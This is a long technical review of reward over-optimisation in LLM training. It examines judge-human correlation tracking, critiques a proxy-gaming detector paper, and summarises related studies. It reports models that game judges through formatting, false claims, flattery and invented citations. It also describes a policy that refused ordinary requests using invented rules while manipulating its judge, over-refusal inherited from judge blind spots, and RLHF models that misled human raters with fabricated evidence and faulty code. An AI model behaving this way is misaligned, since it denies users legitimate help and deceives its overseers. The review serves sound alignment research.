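In offline DPO, the correlation to track is between the implicit reward and human scores on new answers from the current policy. A policy is always the optimal solution for its own implicit reward, so the covariance identity applies. The identity gives the effect of moving the policy slightly further in the same direction, which means multiplying every log-ratio by a number slightly above one. In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.58 under the first policy and −0.94 under the second, so moving further would help the first policy and harm the second, even though their losses are equal. The next training step may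 go in a somewhat different direction, so the correlation is only a guide to its effect.

The implicit reward is cheap to compute, and β has no effect on ρ because it multiplies every score equally. But it differs from an ordinary judge in three ways that matter for measurement:

- It leaves out the term β log Z(x), which varies from prompt to prompt, so only correlations within a prompt are meaningful.
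- It is zero for every answer before training. The reference policy therefore has no ρ, and the baseline has to come from an early checkpoint.
- It changes whenever the policy does. Scoring the early checkpoint's answers again with the latest implicit reward helps to show whether a fall in ρ comes from the new answers or from the new scores.

If a judge labelled the fixed pairs, its agreement with people on those pairs is worth measuring once, before training. Repeating the measurement on later answers would help little in predicting where training is going, because the judge will not label those answers.

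Iterated and online DPO will show the same decline, so the developer should track how well the labelling judge agrees with people on the current policy's answers, preferably by pairwise accuracy. Ideally, people should rate the pairs that will be used in training, because a pair made of the best and worst of many answers can be easier or harder to judge than a random pair.

This is harder to judge when the judge also changes during training. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, one Llama 3 8B model wrote and judged answers for four rounds but was trained as a judge only in the first two. The Spearman correlation between its scores and human rankings rose at first, then fell. The drop may be only sampling error, since the test used 580 answers to 190 prompts. Those answers also came from a fixed dataset, so the correlations measure how the judge changed, not whether the policy had learned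 to exploit it. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other can develop the same blind spots, which only human ratings of the policy's latest answers would reveal.

The labelling judge can still agree with people on new answers when the implicit reward doesn't. In that case, the policy is probably producing answers unlike those in its training pairs, and newly labelled pairs could correct it. If the labelling judge has also stopped agreeing with people, another round would train the policy on the judge's mistakes.

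## How far did the correlation fall when it was tracked checkpoint by checkpoint?

The correlation between a GPT-4 judge and human raters fell from 0.84 at the first fine-tuning checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026), which also proposes a detector to catch the fall early. Because the paper compares the judge with human raters, it is probably the most direct test so far of this correlation as a warning sign. The size of the fall is uncertain, though, because the paper doesn't give the number of human ratings behind each correlation, and some of its details conflict.

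### The experiment

The researchers fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, following instructions, refusing unsafe requests, and answering questions at length with citations. They trained with either DPO or RLHF and used either GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B as the judge, with fixed scoring instructions. They sampled responses from each of the 32 combinations at ten checkpoints. Three people rated each of 1,200 pairs of responses, 300 per task. The raters agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of at least 0.78 on every task.

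The paper gives correlations for individual checkpoints only for DPO on summarisation:

| Judge | ρ at checkpoint 1 | ρ at checkpoint 10 | Alarm at checkpoint | Drop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 3 | 0.12 |

With both judges, more than half of the fall had happened by the time of the alarm.

Some of the gamed responses were about 40% longer without containing more information, some used bullets and headers that raised the score regardless of content, and some added hedging phrases. In one example, a repetitive summary full of bullets and headers got 8.2 out of 10 from the judge but 5.1 from people. A clear, concise summary got 8.1 from the judge and 7.9 from people.

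### How precise the correlations are

If the researchers spread the 1,200 pairs evenly, each combination had fewer than four labelled pairs per checkpoint. Even if they merged the two model sizes and counted both responses in every pair, each correlation would use only about 15 responses. With 15 independent labels, the 95% interval is 0.58 to 0.95 for a ρ of 0.84 and 0.14 to 0.86 for a ρ of 0.61, so a fall between two such estimates could easily be chance.

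They may have collected more labels than that. The paper describes gathering human preferences at every checkpoint. Its detection protocol also specifies 100 human-rated samples during calibration, which would be 3,200 for 32 combinations, well over the 1,200 pairs the paper describes. But neither the main text nor the appendices state how many labels were used to calculate any ρ. It takes about 63 labels per checkpoint to detect the whole fall and about 116 to detect the 0.15 drop that set off the first alarm.

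The paper doesn't specify whether the correlations pool all the posts or compare summaries of the same post, or how the researchers turned choices between two responses into human scores. It also doesn't report the spread of the judge's scores, so we can't rule out that a narrower range accounts for part of the fall.

The paper's plot shows human win rates declining after the alarm, which is puzzling because the correlation was 0.61. For an ideal policy, the covariance identity implies a decline only when the within-prompt correlation is negative. The reported correlations may be pooled, which would hide a loss of agreement within each post. Or the judge may have labelled the DPO pairs only once, so its agreement with people on new responses didn't affect training. The paper doesn't specify whether the pairs were relabelled.

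### The alarm and its lead time

The detector's ρ test raises an alarm when the correlation has dropped by more than the mean drop plus two standard deviations, both estimated in a calibration phase. If ρ only fluctuated at random, with a normal distribution and a known mean and standard deviation, this rule would give a false alarm in 2.3% of checks. Estimating the mean and standard deviation from just five checkpoints, as the paper's protocol does, raises that rate to about 7%.

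Akter and colleagues measure the lead time from the alarm until the human win rate falls below 50%. The median lead was three checkpoints, and the middle half of the leads were between two and four.

The reported alarms came at checkpoints 4 and 3, which conflicts with the protocol, because checkpoints 1 to 5 are reserved for calibration and monitoring starts at checkpoint 6. If those two runs had the median lead, human win rates dropped below 50% at checkpoints 7 and 6. A developer who followed the protocol would then have had one checkpoint of warning in the first run and none in the second.

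Calibrating on those five checkpoints would also have hidden much of the decline. Suppose ρ had dropped by 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.17 from its starting value at the first five checkpoints. Only the 0.15 comes from the paper. The mean drop is 0.094 and the standard deviation is 0.063, so the threshold is 0.22. The total fall of 0.23 would barely exceed it at the end of the run. The researchers may have avoided this problem by taking the mean and standard deviation from other runs, but the paper doesn't describe doing so.

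The protocol also specifies a sliding window of 50 checkpoints for runs that have only ten. This setting may be left over from earlier work on agents that play games and control simulated robots. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) used a window of 50 timesteps and raised an alarm when the correlation between proxy and true reward dropped by more than 0.5. Neither language-model run would have reached that threshold, since ρ fell by only 0.23 and 0.21. The general idea of correlation tracking may transfer from those agents to language models without modification, as the 2026 paper claims, but the threshold does not.

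The protocol makes human ratings optional after calibration. The rest of the detector can work without them, but a developer who skipped them would have no new ρ to track. If the researchers did collect human preferences at all ten checkpoints, the reported correlations don't depend on this shortcut. The paper's overhead figure, 2.1% of training time, covers computing but not the raters' work.

The lead time is also in doubt because the human win rate may not have fallen below 50%. In the paper's experiment on fixing the problem, the run without any intervention had a ρ of 0.61 and a human win rate of 52.1%. That ρ matches the last checkpoint of the GPT-4 summarisation run. If it was the same run, the win rate was still above 50% at the end, so there was no fall below 50% for the alarm to precede. The 52.1% may instead be an average over several runs. The paper doesn't specify whether it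 is, or which opponent the win rate was measured against.

There is also no count of false positives, meaning runs that triggered the warning but did not decline. Without that count, it is hard to judge how useful a three-checkpoint lead is, because a detector that always fired at checkpoint 4 would have a similar lead in any run that declined at checkpoint 7.

### Separating format from content

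The detector's second part, the Evaluator Stress Test, changes a response and checks how the judge's score reacts. One set of five changes alters only the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullets or removing headers, and keeps the length within 5%. Another set of five paraphrases the content or extracts its key points but keeps the format. For each set, Δ is the original response's score minus the average score of the changed versions. The test combines the two as

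G = Δformat / (Δformat + Δcontent + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A G above 0.6 marks the response as gamed, because format accounts for most of what the judge rewarded.

For the clear summary in the earlier example, Δformat was 0.08 and Δcontent was 0.15, so G was about 0.35. For the repetitive one, they were 0.31 and −0.12, so G was about 1.6. G falls outside the range of 0 to 1 when one Δ is negative, although the paper states that it never does. If paraphrasing had raised the repetitive summary's score by 0.40 instead of 0.12, G would have been about −3.4, and the summary would have passed the test despite gaining just as much from its format.

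Δcontent is meant to show how the score responds to changes in the quality of the content. But an automatic audit accepts a changed version only if it means nearly the same as the original, and 91.7% of the content changes passed. A judge that scores only substance should give a faithful paraphrase the same score as the original, so Δcontent would be close to zero. G would then be close to 1 for any response whose format had raised its score even slightly.

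Across the summarisation runs, adding bullets and headers raised the judge's score by 0.23 on average, while paraphrasing lowered it by 0.08. Akter and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy exploited the format. The result shows that the judge is biased towards bullets and headers, but if adding them still raises the score, the policy had not fully exploited that bias. Removing existing bullets and headers would better test how much the policy had gained from them.

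### A gap in the proof

The paper also offers a proof that a high G guarantees a gap between judge and human scores. For a threshold τ, it claims that J − H is on average at least τ/(1 − τ) · Δcontent, minus allowances for errors in the audit. The main step rewrites the gap for a response y in terms of a reformatted version y′:

J(y) − H(y) ≥ [J(y) − J(y′)] + [J(y′) − H(y′)] − δ

Here δ is the most that reformatting can change the human score. The first bracket is Δformat, and a high G puts a lower limit on it. The second bracket is the judge's error on the reformatted version. The final bound omits this error without justification, which is valid only if the judge scores the reformatted version at least as high as people do.

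The bound fails in the following example. Suppose people give both the original and the reformatted version an 8, while the judge gives the original a 7, the reformatted version a 5 and a paraphrase a 6. Then Δformat is 2, Δcontent is 1 and G is 0.67, above the threshold of 0.6. Under the bound, the judge should overrate the original by at least 1.5 points, but the judge underrates it by 1.

The judge's error, J − H, must be at least Δformat − δ higher for the original than for the reformatted version. In the example, the error is −1 for the original and −3 for the reformatted version. A large Δformat can therefore show that the judge rewarded formatting more than people would have, but not that it overrates the response as a whole.

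### How well the detector found gamed responses

A third part checks for answers that become more accurate while the reasoning behind them becomes less valid. An ensemble combines all three parts, and the researchers compared its flags with human labels of gaming. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that people labeled as gamed, and *recall* is the share of gamed responses that the detector flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean.

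| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Response length only | 0.534 |
| Bullets and headers only | 0.565 |
| KL regularisation | 0.652 |
| Disagreement among reward models | 0.687 |
| Correlation tracking without the stress test | 0.694 |
| Judge with stricter instructions | 0.700 |
| Full ensemble | 0.734 |
| Full ensemble and stricter judge | 0.789 |

The abstract gives a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, which match the results for only one combination, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge. Across all labelled responses, precision was 71.7% and recall was 75.2%.

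People judged about 17% of the 1,200 instances to be gamed, or roughly 205. The ensemble therefore found about nine more of them than correlation tracking did, with about seven fewer false alarms. The row for correlation tracking has exactly the same precision and recall as the version of the ensemble that drops the stress test but keeps the reasoning check, so tracking ρ alone may have done somewhat worse.

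It is also unclear how ρ could flag a single response, since it measures correlation across a set of responses. If each checkpoint contributed the same number of responses, flagging everything from checkpoint 4 onwards would give a precision of at most about 24%, even if all the gaming happened there. The reported precision is 68.1%, so the researchers must have used another rule. If that rule compared the judge's score with the human score for each response, it was based on much the same information as the people who labelled the gaming had.

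The method's recall depended strongly on the type of gaming. The researchers made 150 examples of each of three kinds of gaming that don't rely on format, and three people checked them.

| Type of gaming | Stress test | Correlation tracking | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user to please | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
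| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test's low recall in the last three rows makes sense, because turning a false claim into a bullet point doesn't make it any less convincing to the judge. Human ratings can reveal such claims if the raters notice them. The results support using the two methods together, although recall alone doesn't show how many honest responses each would wrongly flag.

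Akter and colleagues also applied the thresholds from Llama 3 8B to two other models without retuning. Average F1 was 0.741 for Mistral 7B and 0.727 for Qwen 2 7B, compared with 0.732 for Llama. This suggests the method isn't specific to Llama, but the 1,200 labelled pairs came from the Llama runs. The researchers don't report how many labels they used for the other two models.

### Gaming rates under DPO and RLHF

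DPO had a higher gaming rate than RLHF in all 16 comparisons with the same task, model size and judge, by 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The average rate was 18.7% for DPO and 17.0% for RLHF. The 70-billion-parameter policies also had slightly higher rates than the 8-billion ones in every comparison, whereas Rafailov and colleagues had found larger models more robust to over-optimisation. The two studies measured different things, so the results needn't conflict.

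With 37 or 38 labelled pairs per combination, sampling error alone should give the differences between the DPO and RLHF rates a standard deviation of about nine points, but all 16 differences lie within 1.5 points of one another. Such consistency would require thousands of independent labels per combination. The rates may come from the detector's own flags on a much larger number of responses, but the paper doesn't explain them. They are weak evidence that DPO is more prone to gaming than RLHF.

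### Intervening when the detector fires

In a final experiment, the detector checked a batch of responses at each checkpoint. If it flagged more than 10% of them, the researchers cut the judge's scores for the exploitative responses by 20%, randomised the judge, filtered the flagged responses out of the training data, or combined these measures.

| Setup | Human win rate | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.1% | 0.61 |
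| More computing, no detector | 54.2% | 0.65 |
| More filtering, no detector | 53.8% | 0.63 |
| Data filtering | 56.3% | 0.75 |
| Judge randomisation | 58.7% | 0.79 |
| Format penalty | 60.4% | 0.82 |
| All three | 60.4% | 0.82 |
| All except judge randomisation | 57.6% | 0.78 |
| All except format penalty | 57.2% | 0.76 |
| All except data filtering | 60.0% | 0.81 |

The headline gain is 8.3 points, from 52.1% to 60.4%, or 6.2 points when compared with the run that only had more compute. The paper doesn't give the number of human comparisons. With 300 per setup, the 95% margin of error on the 8.3-point gain would be about eight points.

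Some of the rows are hard to reconcile. The format penalty alone reached 60.4%, but the penalty with data filtering reached only 57.6%. That would suggest filtering does harm, yet removing it from the full set of interventions made the result slightly worse. Random variation between runs could explain the mismatch, in which case the differences between the interventions mean little.

The experiment also lacks a run that applied the format penalty from the start, which would show whether the penalty works just as well without the detector. The result still suggests that making a judge reward formatting less can lead to responses people prefer, which is useful even if the timing of the alarm made no difference.

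### Human scores over rounds of revision

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is a useful earlier comparison because it explains clearly how people rated the text. In the study, language models revised 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of a model scored an essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback, and another copy rewrote the essay in response. This ran for five rounds, with GPT-3.5 in both roles and then with GPT-4. Neither model was trained during the study, so all the optimisation happened through the text of the conversation.

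Three people scored each draft, using the same instructions as the judge. The 23 raters had degrees in the humanities or taught in the field, and none saw two drafts from the same sequence of revisions. The average for each round and setting therefore comes from about 69 human ratings.

With GPT-3.5, judge and human scores were similar for the original essays. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both people and the judge saw continued improvement. For depth, detail and style, human scores stopped rising after one round or dropped in the last few. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but human scores rose again in later rounds, so the gap was smaller.

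When the judge and the writer, two copies of the same model, saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from people's, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the copies saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the scoring instructions in the same way.

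A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 also scored each draft without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The revised essays alone therefore did little to inflate the scores, and much of the inflation came from the original judge having read the earlier rounds. In training, a frozen judge normally sees each response on its own. The fresh copy is closer to that judge, and its scores showed little sign of gaming.

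The study reports average scores, not correlations across essays, so it can't confirm that ρ fell. It does show judge and human scores diverging under optimisation, with human scores as the standard and a known number of ratings. Pan and colleagues mention two other studies from about the same time, but one used simulated people and the other relied mainly on automatic measures of quality, with a single human annotator in one experiment.

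Independent studies also support the claim that judges reward style. Zhang and colleagues showed this directly in experiments with lists. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, though it used benchmarks instead of human ratings as its standard. Together with the decline that OpenAI's labellers saw in 2020, these findings make it plausible that ρ fell in the summarisation runs, but they don't support the specific values of 0.84 and 0.61 or the claim of three checkpoints of warning.

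Nobody seems to have independently replicated those correlations. A replication would not need more labels than the original. If the researchers had used all 1,200 labels on a single run, they would have had 120 per checkpoint, just enough to detect the 0.15 drop that triggered the first alarm.

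## Can a judge that agrees with people still be gamed?

A judge that agrees with people can still be gamed. High agreement before training is a fairly weak predictor of how training will turn out, and even during training the correlation can stay high while the responses get worse. This happens, for instance, when every response uses the same trick, or when the trick works on the human raters as well as on the judge.

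### Agreement before training

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of response pairs with known preferences. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well that accuracy predicts the result of training. They made ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the labels in each one's training data. Each reward model served as the gold judge for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations of gold judge and training judge.

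For each combination, the researchers optimised against the training judge, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. They then divided the resulting gain in gold score by the gain from optimising directly against the gold judge. If using the training judge added 1.5 points and using the gold judge added 2, the result would be 0.75.

The training judge's agreement with the gold judge on RewardBench pairs correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Agreement therefore accounted for about 56% of the variation in the ratio for best-of-n and 41% for PPO. Judges that agreed with the gold judge almost equally often could lead to quite different policies.

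One reason is that a judge's errors matter more when they follow a pattern. Suppose two judges each pick the better response in 80% of pairs. The first makes mistakes at random, while the second is wrong whenever the worse response contains a list. A policy can raise its score with the second judge by writing lists, but it can't learn a general way to exploit random mistakes. Flipping labels at random probably produces mostly random errors, so real reward models with equal accuracy may differ even more than these ten did.

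The choice of pairs in the benchmark also matters. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred response was among the best and the rejected one was middling. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor responses worked better. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so it depends more on the judge's accuracy among very good responses. Testing the judges on responses from the model they were about to train brought no consistent improvement. That is not very surprising, because those responses came from the model before training, and training changes the responses it gives.

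Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 existing reward models on mathematics problems. They generated 1,024 responses to each problem and tracked what happened as the reward model picked its favourite from more and more of them. The standard was either the correctness of the answer or a gold reward model, never human opinion. They summarised each reward model's behaviour as

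γ = (area between the judge's curve and the true curve) / (area under the true curve)

If the true gain averages 1 point over the range and the judge's score is always half a point higher, γ is 0.5. The paper calls γ the "degree of overoptimization", but like any gap between averages, it can be large even if true quality never falls. Still, γ was closely related to how well the policies did after PPO, with an r² above 0.7. (r² is the square of the correlation, or the share of variation that one measure explains in the other.)

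Measuring γ took over 500,000 model calls per reward model, so the researchers looked for a test that would predict it with fewer calls. They compared 16 ways of building a benchmark from correct and incorrect solutions. The table shows how well accuracy on five of them predicted γ for two policies, with correctness as the standard. When there are several solutions, the reward model has to score every correct one above every incorrect one.

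| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | One, from a GPT-4 model without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from the same GPT-4 model | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
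| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row shows how RewardBench tests mathematics, and that method predicted almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words) and the machine-written ones about 407, so a reward model could get many pairs right by favouring short answers. In the last row, the solutions are more alike in style and come from many models, which makes such shortcuts less useful.

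A benchmark that predicts γ very well isn't necessarily the best predictor of PPO results. One benchmark design had an r² near 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO results, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO results. With 14 reward models, though, differences of that size could be due to chance.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people rate the trained policies, which neither study above did. Their paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, is the full report of LMArena's experiment with nine reward models and 12,190 human votes. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's top-ranked response became the chosen response in a DPO pair, and a random lower-ranked response became the rejected one.

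Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor the researchers found of the policies' final scores, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Using each reward model's accuracy on its weaker prompt categories instead of its average accuracy raised the correlation slightly, to 0.80. The researchers' explanation is that a policy can exploit any area where its judge is weak. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the human votes.

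The untrained model scored 1178 on the voting site's scale. Four of the nine policies scored clearly higher. The best reached 1216, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of votes against the untrained model. A fifth scored 1189, within the margin of error. The remaining four scored between 1172 and 1176, so training had brought no detectable benefit. All nine reward models were popular and had done well on RewardBench. The policy trained with InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 1204, but the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version scored only 1173.

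When judges are all fairly good, differences in their benchmark scores may hardly affect the policies trained against them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models that score between 55.5 and 68.5 on its benchmark. After PPO, the policies trained against them had average scores between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation across the eight pairs of scores is about −0.2, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The policies were scored on benchmarks, not by human votes.

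### A positive correlation while true reward falls

Measuring agreement during training is better but not foolproof. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards that each differed plausibly from the true reward, for example by ignoring the political downsides of pandemic restrictions. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward. Formulas computed both the proxy and true rewards, and the experiment involved no language models or human raters.

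The researchers then tested whether this happened only because the proxies were poor. For a given network size, they ran an agent from very early in training and the agent with the highest proxy reward 30 times each, then correlated proxy and true reward across each agent's runs. The correlation was lower for the trained agent but still high. It was negative in only one of the four settings, the traffic simulator, where average speed stood in for commute time. The correlation was somewhat informative, because very highly correlated rewards showed no hacking and negatively correlated ones showed the most.

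The correlation can be positive even when the policy is bad, because all 30 runs come from the same agent. Differences between the runs probably reflect luck and circumstances more than behaviour. Light traffic, for example, raises average speed and shortens commutes whatever the agent does. Pooling easy and hard prompts causes the same problem.

Thirty runs also give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the measured value is 0.8, the 95% interval is 0.62 to 0.90, so a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed.

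Sudden changes in behaviour are even harder to catch. In four of the five harmful cases, true reward dropped sharply once the agent's network passed a certain size. In the traffic simulator, small networks learned to merge cars onto the motorway with little disruption, while large ones blocked the ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic example. If an agent always or never blocks the ramp, its runs can't be used to compare the two rewards with and without the exploit.

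### When every response uses the same trick

The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose a policy learns to end its responses by claiming to have checked every fact. The judge adds four points for this claim. People find it irritating and take off one point. Before the policy learns the trick, five responses have human scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 and judge scores of −1, −2, 0, 2 and 1. The table shows what happens as the trick spreads from the worst response to the best.

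| Responses with the trick | Mean J | Mean H | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5.8 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 5.6 | −0.61 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 5.4 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 5.2 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.80 |

The correlation collapses when only some responses use the trick, then recovers completely once they all do. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change ρ, so a developer who measured it only at the first and last stages would conclude that nothing had happened, even though the judge's average score had risen by four points and people liked the responses less.

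The final ρ of 0.80 is correct, but by the covariance identity it indicates only where slightly more optimisation would lead, and it leaves out any harm already done. Once every response contains the sentence, the policy can't gain any more from it, and the main way left to raise the judge's score is to write better responses. Human scores may therefore start to rise again, but from 5 instead of 6.

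Frequent measurements would catch the dip if the trick spreads slowly enough. A more reliable check is to compare the current policy's responses with the reference policy's on the same prompts. Raters who don't know which policy wrote each response would score the current policy's one point lower on average, while the judge scores them four points higher. With the spread of human scores in this example, about 31 ratings of each set give an 80% chance of detecting the one-point drop.

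The developer can also calculate ρ over the two sets together. In the example, ρ is 0.80 within both the old responses and the new ones, but only 0.16 over all ten. If the raters already score some of the reference policy's responses at each checkpoint, neither comparison needs extra labels.

### Equal agreement with a gold judge, opposite results

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied more recent judges in a controlled experiment, reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The gold judge was a model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some gave a score straight away, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned to reason by copying the gold judge's reasoning, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.

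The researchers used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. They then tested the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

With non-reasoning judges of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores fell later in training while the training judges' scores kept rising. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the decline. With the reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising, slowly at first, then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

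Agreement with the gold judge before training gave no hint of this difference. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha on 738 test examples.

| Training judge | Alpha | Gold score later in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a checklist for each prompt | 0.897 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.859 | rose |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.893 | rose |
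| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 0.851 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | fell |

The judge that agreed most with people led to a fall in gold scores. Two judges with almost identical agreement, 0.859 and 0.860, had opposite results.

The rising gold scores were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them followed the same strategy. The policy refused ordinary requests, justified the refusals with invented rules, and added text that presented the refusal to the judge as the correct response. Liu and colleagues had already warned the gold judge about manipulation in its instructions, and several further attempts to make it recognise the pattern failed.

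The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard V2, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put it ahead of several much stronger models. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but a second policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 86% on those prompts and 91% on creative writing. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model.

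No people rated these responses, but someone who asks for an essay and gets a refusal is unlikely to be satisfied. If the researchers had looked only at gold scores, they would have reported that reasoning judges solve the problem. Agreement between the training judge and the gold judge would not have exposed the gaming either, since both gave the responses high scores. Copying the gold judge's reasoning may even have made the gaming worse, because a judge that reasons like the gold judge is likely to overrate the same responses. Results that rely on a gold judge, including much of the evidence on over-optimisation, are therefore less certain for policies trained long enough to find responses that the gold judge overrates.

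ρ is also hard to interpret in this experiment because, by the end, the training judges gave nearly all the policies close to the maximum score of 9. Such a narrow range can by itself lower ρ or make it impossible to calculate. An average score near the top of a judge's scale is a reason to read the responses, whatever ρ is.

### Blind spots that pass from judge to policy

A judge that is right about most responses can still do a lot of damage in one area. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know." An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. Each run used 750 training questions. The judges were language models of similar size, given the question and the answer but no reference answer.

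At their default settings, some judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policy learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore made those judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only the 35% of answers it was most confident about.

Llama 3.1 8B could originally name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After training with a strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, although none of these questions had appeared in training. When the researchers prevented it from giving that answer, it got 94% of the refused questions right, so the training had left most of this knowledge intact.

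The cause was the judge's verdicts on 12 training questions about former states that Llama had answered correctly. The judge had rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then set the 12 verdicts by hand and kept the rest the same. With a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key, accepting all 12 led to a refusal rate of 5% on the new questions, and rejecting all 12 led to a rate of 90%. Those 12 verdicts are 1.6% of the training set, so changing them would barely affect the judge's overall agreement with the truth.

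A second experiment supports the earlier point about patterned mistakes. The researchers built a grader that accepted about 35% of wrong answers at random, but its verdict on a given answer to a given question never changed. The policy learned to exploit this on the training questions, where the grader came to accept 83–85% of its wrong answers. On new questions the grader accepted only 35–36%, no better than chance. When the grader instead favoured long answers, the policy wrote longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. What the policy learned to exploit carried over to new questions when the grader consistently preferred a kind of question or a style of answer, but not when its mistakes were specific to individual answers.

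The usual summary figures did not reveal the blind spot. Policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5% of the new questions they could have answered, compared with 26.6% for policies trained with a grader that rejected answers at random and produced as many refusals overall. But the strict judges' policies concentrated their refusals on certain topics. Replacing one judge with a majority vote of five didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. After training with the five-judge vote, the two models still no longer gave 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states they had known.

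Tracking ρ on new answers could miss this too. Once the policy stops answering questions about former states, the judge's mistakes on those answers disappear from the sample, and its measured agreement with the truth could even improve. Yue and Vance recommend counting, for each type of question, the judge's rejections of correct answers before training and the policy's refusals afterwards.

The study judged correctness using an answer key supplemented by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Crowd workers checked 200 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 93% of those on which they reached a decision. The study covers only short answers, and a test for the same effect in a different task was inconclusive, so it isn't clear whether blind spots spread the same way when models write essays or give advice.

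### When people are misled too

So far, H has stood for what people really want. In practice, H is the score that particular raters give in limited time, and a policy can learn to raise that score without improving its answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used ordinary RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and to write programs for coding problems from the APPS dataset. Both tasks had known correct answers. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

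After RLHF, people approved of more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. On the reading questions, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and arguments that were hard to fault. On the coding problems, they wrote faulty programs that still passed people's simple tests. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive anyone, but training rewarded answers that looked correct, so a wrong answer that looked correct received as much reward as a right one.

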